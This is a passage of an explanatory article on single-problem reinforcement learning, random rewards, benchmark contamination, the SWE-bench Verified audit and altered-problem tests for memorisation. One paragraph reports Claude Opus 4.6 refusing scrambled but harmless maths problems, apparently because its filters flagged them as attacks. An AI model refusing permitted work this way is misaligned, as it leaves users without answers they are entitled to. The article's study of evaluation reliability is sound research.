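The content of the problem matters too. Training on just the last step of the wind problem, finding the cube root of 2,048, gave an average score of 30.0%, little better than training with a reward for format. The full problem requires several steps, so it gives the model more kinds of reasoning to try.

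They then changed the stored answer and recorded the best MATH500 score in each case:

| Stored answer to the wind problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the original | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the correct value | 73.4% |
| 4, which the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| A huge number that the model never gives | 64.4% |

If the model never gives the answer that earns a reward, only the other parts of training, such as the entropy bonus, have an effect. When the rewarded answer is 4, the model earns rewards and learns to produce it, which makes its other answers worse. It therefore matters which attempts are rewarded, even with a single problem.

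### Were the test problems in the pretraining data?

If the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, the training might have helped it recall their answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. They argue that this explains why models in related work improved even with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised this model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025.

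Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the training method can still favour answers that were already likely. It limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability, typically to 20% of its starting value in either direction. Once the probability passes a limit, the method ignores updates that would move it further but still applies those that would bring it back. A word with a probability of 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be above 100%, so only the lower limit can affect it, by helping to bring its probability back up. If the model has memorised an answer, this bias could make it more likely to give that answer.

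To test their explanation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on 700 of them. The model improved steadily when rewards were correct but not when they were random. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question still open, partly because the studies used different models and settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

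Memorised test problems can't easily explain all the gains from training on a single problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva Math problem and found that it could complete only 0.37% of the problems. Yet training on the wind problem raised its score on that test from 11.0% to 27.9%. Better formatting may account for much of this gain, but recall of the test problems probably does not. AIME 2025, a newer test, provides only weak evidence, because the smaller model's gain of 2.5 points there amounts to less than one of the 30 questions.

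### Other models and other tasks

How much a single problem helps depends a lot on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lacks the extra mathematical pretraining, rose from an average of 2.0% to 15.0% with the wind problem and 22.0% with all 1,209 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 17.5% to 19.0% with one problem and 19.8% with the full set, but these results were close only because neither training set improved the model much.

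In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two models on tasks the models could already do to different degrees, and measured this ability by how often at least one of several attempts was right. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on one randomly chosen problem, which was a mathematics problem for MATH500 and a logic problem for the other two tests.

| Model and test | Before | One problem | Full set |
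|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 58.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 60.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem improved both models' performance on Operation, a set of reasoning tasks that they could often solve within several attempts before training. Neither model could complete Operation's questions from memory, so the gains did not require leaked test problems. On the SynLogic puzzles, which both models nearly always failed at first, training on one problem brought no improvement, but training on the full set brought large gains.

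Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained the models on single logic puzzles that they could sometimes solve. The models soon solved the training puzzle reliably and got better at puzzles of the same type, but not at puzzles of other types.

### Why one problem can be enough

These results suggest that the model already has general features for solving such problems, and that training changes how often it uses them rather than teaching it a new feature from one example. Rewarding a model for guessing one person's birthday would teach it nothing about anyone else's, but the wind problem requires steps that also occur in other problems, such as setting up an equation and substituting numbers.

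A single problem also produces much more varied training material than a single sentence does. The model trains on more than a million of its own attempts, which reach the answer in different ways, whereas a model fine-tuned on one wording of a fact sees the same words each time.

Rahman and colleagues tested the role of earlier training more directly. Llama models learned to answer a small set of training problems faster than Qwen models did, but improved less on other problems. The Llama models' written reasoning often did not support their answers, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. The researchers then gave a Llama model more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning on a small set of problems generalised to other problems. The fine-tuning was necessary for this, and the extra pretraining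 strengthened its effect.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, were active before and after training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions activated many new heads that mostly stayed active, while reinforcement learning left only a few new ones and mainly adjusted existing mechanisms. The study used large sets of problems, so its findings may not hold for training on a single problem.

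Reinforcement learning is not always limited to existing abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that it can extend the range of problems a model can solve. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), whether a model learns a new behaviour depends on how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success. If the chance of success is p, a group of eight contains at least one with probability

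1 − (1 − p)⁸

The original model answers 12.8 in 6.3% of attempts, which gives each group about a 41% chance of containing a rewarded answer, so around 52 of the 128 groups in the first step contain one. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, there would be about one success in every 1,000 steps.

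## Test problems seen in training and the same problems altered

Developers judge language models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most benchmarks are public, so their problems and solutions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised the answer to a problem scores as well on it as a model that can solve it, so its score overstates how well it will do on new problems. Some researchers suspect that contamination explains why reinforcement learning with random rewards can raise benchmark scores.

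### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software, using 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the real repair, and has to fix it. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

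In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. One was that many tests failed correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

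- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a program to read a certain kind of annotation, but the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the original repair had dealt with three, and the tests checked all three.
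- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were unusually hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of the research group's own results, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

The other reason was memorisation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the software had gained this setting at about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some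 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification code.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish a count. A model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out. Faulty tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, but a model can also pass a faulty test because it remembers the name that the test requires.

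If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, no score above 83.6% could come from skill alone. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it must have solved at least 51 of them. Some may have been solvable by a lucky guess about the names the programmers would use, but differences between scores in this range are weak evidence of differences in skill.

They may still be some guide to large differences between models. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had a model compare each solution with the original repair and estimate the probability that it was memorised. Removing the most suspicious 8% to 15% of tasks reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points on any of three related benchmarks. However, when Anthropic put those tasks back, the older models' scores fell and Mythos Preview's did not. Anthropic considers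 this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it had similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), released in October, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and the best systems now solve almost every task. Models may still have memorised solutions, because the original software fixes are public and older than the models. Faulty marking also affects benchmarks outside software. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited, and concluded that the benchmarks substantially understated what the best models could do.

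### Three ways to alter a problem

One way to detect memorisation is to alter a problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. The simplest change is to the names and numbers. Suppose a problem says that a baker sells 14 loaves at £3 each and spends £20 on flour, and asks how much is left. The answer is 14 × 3 − 20 = 22. In the altered version, a florist sells 23 bunches at £4 each and spends £35 on flowers, so the answer is 23 × 4 − 35 = 57. A model that has memorised "22" fails the altered version, but one that has learned to multiply and then subtract passes, even if it doesn't check whether that method fits the problem.

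Changing a condition so that the old method no longer works can catch that second habit. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give a presentation. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three sit in consecutive seats, so the probability of choosing one of them is 10/120 = 1/12. In the altered problem, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but with the second presenter in the middle. This happens in a third of the consecutive cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in about 30% of its wrong answers it treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

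The third method is to write new problems of equal difficulty. A partner for the baker problem might be "Three minibuses have 15 seats each, and 21 seats stay empty. How many people are on board?" This also takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and the answer, 24, is about as large, but the story is different. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 new problems written in this way to imitate GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), GSM1k was matched to GSM8K on how often people solve the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

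### An experiment with logic puzzles

Outsiders rarely know which problems a commercial model was trained on. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models on their own puzzles. The puzzles concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says "Bob is a knave", and Bob says "We are both knights". Whether Ann's statement is true or false, exactly one of them is a knight. Bob's statement is therefore false, so he is the knave and Ann is the knight. If Bob instead says "We are not both knights", his statement is true, so he is the knight and Ann is the knave.

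A program generated puzzles with two to eight people, changed one statement or part of one, and calculated the new solution. Xie and colleagues then measured memorisation as

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 950 of 1,000 puzzles but only 450 of those after they are altered, its memorisation score is 0.5, because it fails the altered version of 500 puzzles it had solved. A careless mistake on an altered puzzle also counts as memorisation, so this definition differs from defining memorisation as getting an example right only because it was in the training data.

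Researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Scores were higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, as expected if the models had memorised them. Changing a puzzle's logic caused more failures than changing its wording.

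The same training also made the models better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this kind, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the new ones.

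Llama's memorisation score rose during training, even though Llama failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles once they were altered. The score multiplies that share by the share of all puzzles solved. Suppose a model solves 40% of puzzles and fails 70% of those when they are altered. Its score is 0.28. If it later solves 90% and fails half of those when they are altered, its score rises to 0.45, although it now solves 45% of the puzzles in both forms, up from 12%. A high memorisation score can therefore accompany improved reasoning.

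Xie and colleagues ran two further tests for signs of reasoning in models trained only on answers. In the first, probes on Llama's middle layers separated true from false statements about a puzzle almost perfectly. The probes were scored on the same statements used to fit them, which inflates accuracy. The better evidence is that the probes did worse on the model before fine-tuning. In the second test, they trained Llama on puzzles whose answers were all wrong about at least one person, and it still improved on new puzzles. They suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that remained correct, but this explanation seems incomplete because their procedure made more than half of the roles wrong on average. GPT-4o-mini did not benefit from training when every answer was wrong, but it did when no more than half were wrong.

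### Older score drops and newer models

Early tests with altered problems often found large drops in accuracy. GSM-Symbolic (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers, and reported lower accuracy for all 25 models tested. In another of its tests, accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems had one added clause that seemed relevant but wasn't, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). On GSM1k, some models lost up to eight percentage points, but the leading ones lost little or nothing.

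Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of change on 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some models from early 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Original | Altered, old method works | Altered, old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
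| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The best of these models no longer had trouble with new numbers but still lost about 15 points when the method had to change. *PHANTOM RECALL*, published later in 2025, altered 149 well-known logic puzzles, and the best model, o3, solved 60% of them.

On several tests from 2026, leading models' scores dropped little or not at all. Anthropic had found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about reading charts. It altered 100 of the questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered questions than on the originals. Claude Mythos Preview also scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training data ended. This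 is strong evidence that it could solve new problems of this kind, though the contest has only six problems.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two smaller open models. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. Its safety filters may have wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The test is better at measuring whether models can cope with strange text than whether they have memorised the problems, because a model that decodes a problem is left with the original problem and its original answer.

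Other tests from 2026 still find substantial drops:

- *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, and models solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks at the first attempt. Changing the names used in the code had the largest effect.
- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading but irrelevant information to graduate economics problems. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, both for models that reason before answering and for those that don't.
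- *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote problems to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes gave the original answer. One worked out the correct new answer, −1, then argued that it could not be negative and changed it to 20, the answer to the original. This happened less often with newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

Changing the numbers in school mathematics problems now has little effect on the strongest models' accuracy, but unfamiliar names or misleading details still lower it in some cases.

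### Are the altered problems simply harder?

A model may do worse on altered problems because they are harder, even if it has memorised nothing. The florist problem has larger numbers than the baker problem, for instance, and small models make more mistakes with larger numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found this flaw in GSM-Symbolic. They measured the burden of the numbers n in a problem as

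γ = Σ log₁₀ n

which is 2.9 for the baker problem and 3.5 for the florist problem. They retested 20 of the original models, all with fewer than 30 billion weights, and took into account that some problems are harder than others. Only eight models had a drop too large to put down to chance. For four of those eight, the drop was no longer significant after an adjustment for larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues could attribute the drop to patterns learned from the training data in only two models.

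This does not prove that the other models had memorised nothing, because the test was not very sensitive. With 100 original problems and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone can easily move a score by up to eight points.

A better control is to alter problems that a model has probably not seen in the same way as those it has:

effect of having seen the problems = (drop on seen problems) − (drop on unseen problems)

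If the changes make both groups harder by the same amount, the extra difficulty cancels out. MATH has one part meant for training and another for testing, and Huang and colleagues reported accuracy on each. The table shows the results of applying the formula to their published accuracies, using only the changes that keep the solution method the same.

| Model | Training part: original, altered | Test part: original, altered | Effect in points |
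|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3, 7.3 | 5.2, 7.8 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1, 35.4 | 24.4, 26.1 | 11.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.9, 93.3 | 94.8, 97.4 | 3.2 |

With so few problems, only MetaMath's figure is clearly too large to be due to chance. The formula can also underestimate the effect, because models may have seen the test part too.

Another control is to compare a model with one whose training data ended before the benchmark's release, but this is rarely possible. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and nine of the benchmarks were released before any model's training data ended.

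Retesting a model only on problems it has already solved can also produce a false drop. *Reveree* (2026) did this with security puzzles it had renamed and reworded. If a model solves certain puzzles only half the time, it will fail about half of the ones it solved before on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. Despite this bias, solve rates on one of the two sets of puzzles changed by at most five points, so the exact names and wording mattered little there. That doesn't rule out memorisation, because *Reveree* also reports that models recalled answers in that set from the descriptions alone.

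Altered problems can also be easier than the originals, which hides memorisation. The three models did better on the altered CharXiv questions, which suggests that these were slightly easier. If so, memorisation may have raised the original scores a little without making them higher than the altered scores.

### What the test can tell someone deploying a model

If a model gets 90% of the original problems right and 70% of equally difficult altered ones, 70% is the better forecast for new work of the same kind. An ordinary test score doesn't show this gap, just as it didn't show that a classifier was telling cows from camels by the ground they stood on. But doing well on altered problems is weaker evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of work.

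Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The standard methods for removing test problems from training data rely mostly on matching text, and none of those they tried caught more than 6.5% of these reworded copies.

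They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out. It did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so a small gain might not have shown. When reworded copies made up only four in 10,000 training items, about the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. The model had learned something that helped with new MuSR problems but perhaps not with other tests. Changing the names and numbers in MuSR would probably not reveal such a limit, because the gain extends to MuSR problems the model has never seen.

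A solution can also pass a benchmark's tests without being usable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review solutions that had passed its tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these solutions.

Contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. The title of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* suggests that this is uncommon, but *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a clear exception in forecasting. Large commercial models were 35.8% better than smaller ones run on a user's own computer. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, the advantage was only 8.9%.

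A company can avoid part of the problem by testing a model on its own unpublished tasks and changing the conditions that are likely to change in use. This does not remove every risk. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set deals with only one. A small private test can also miss a serious gap. By a common rule, with n original and n altered problems and an accuracy of about p, the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect is

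2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the smallest gap between original and altered problems that the test can reliably detect is 16 percentage points with 100 problems in each set and five points with 1,000. Comparing each altered problem with its own original usually makes the test more sensitive.
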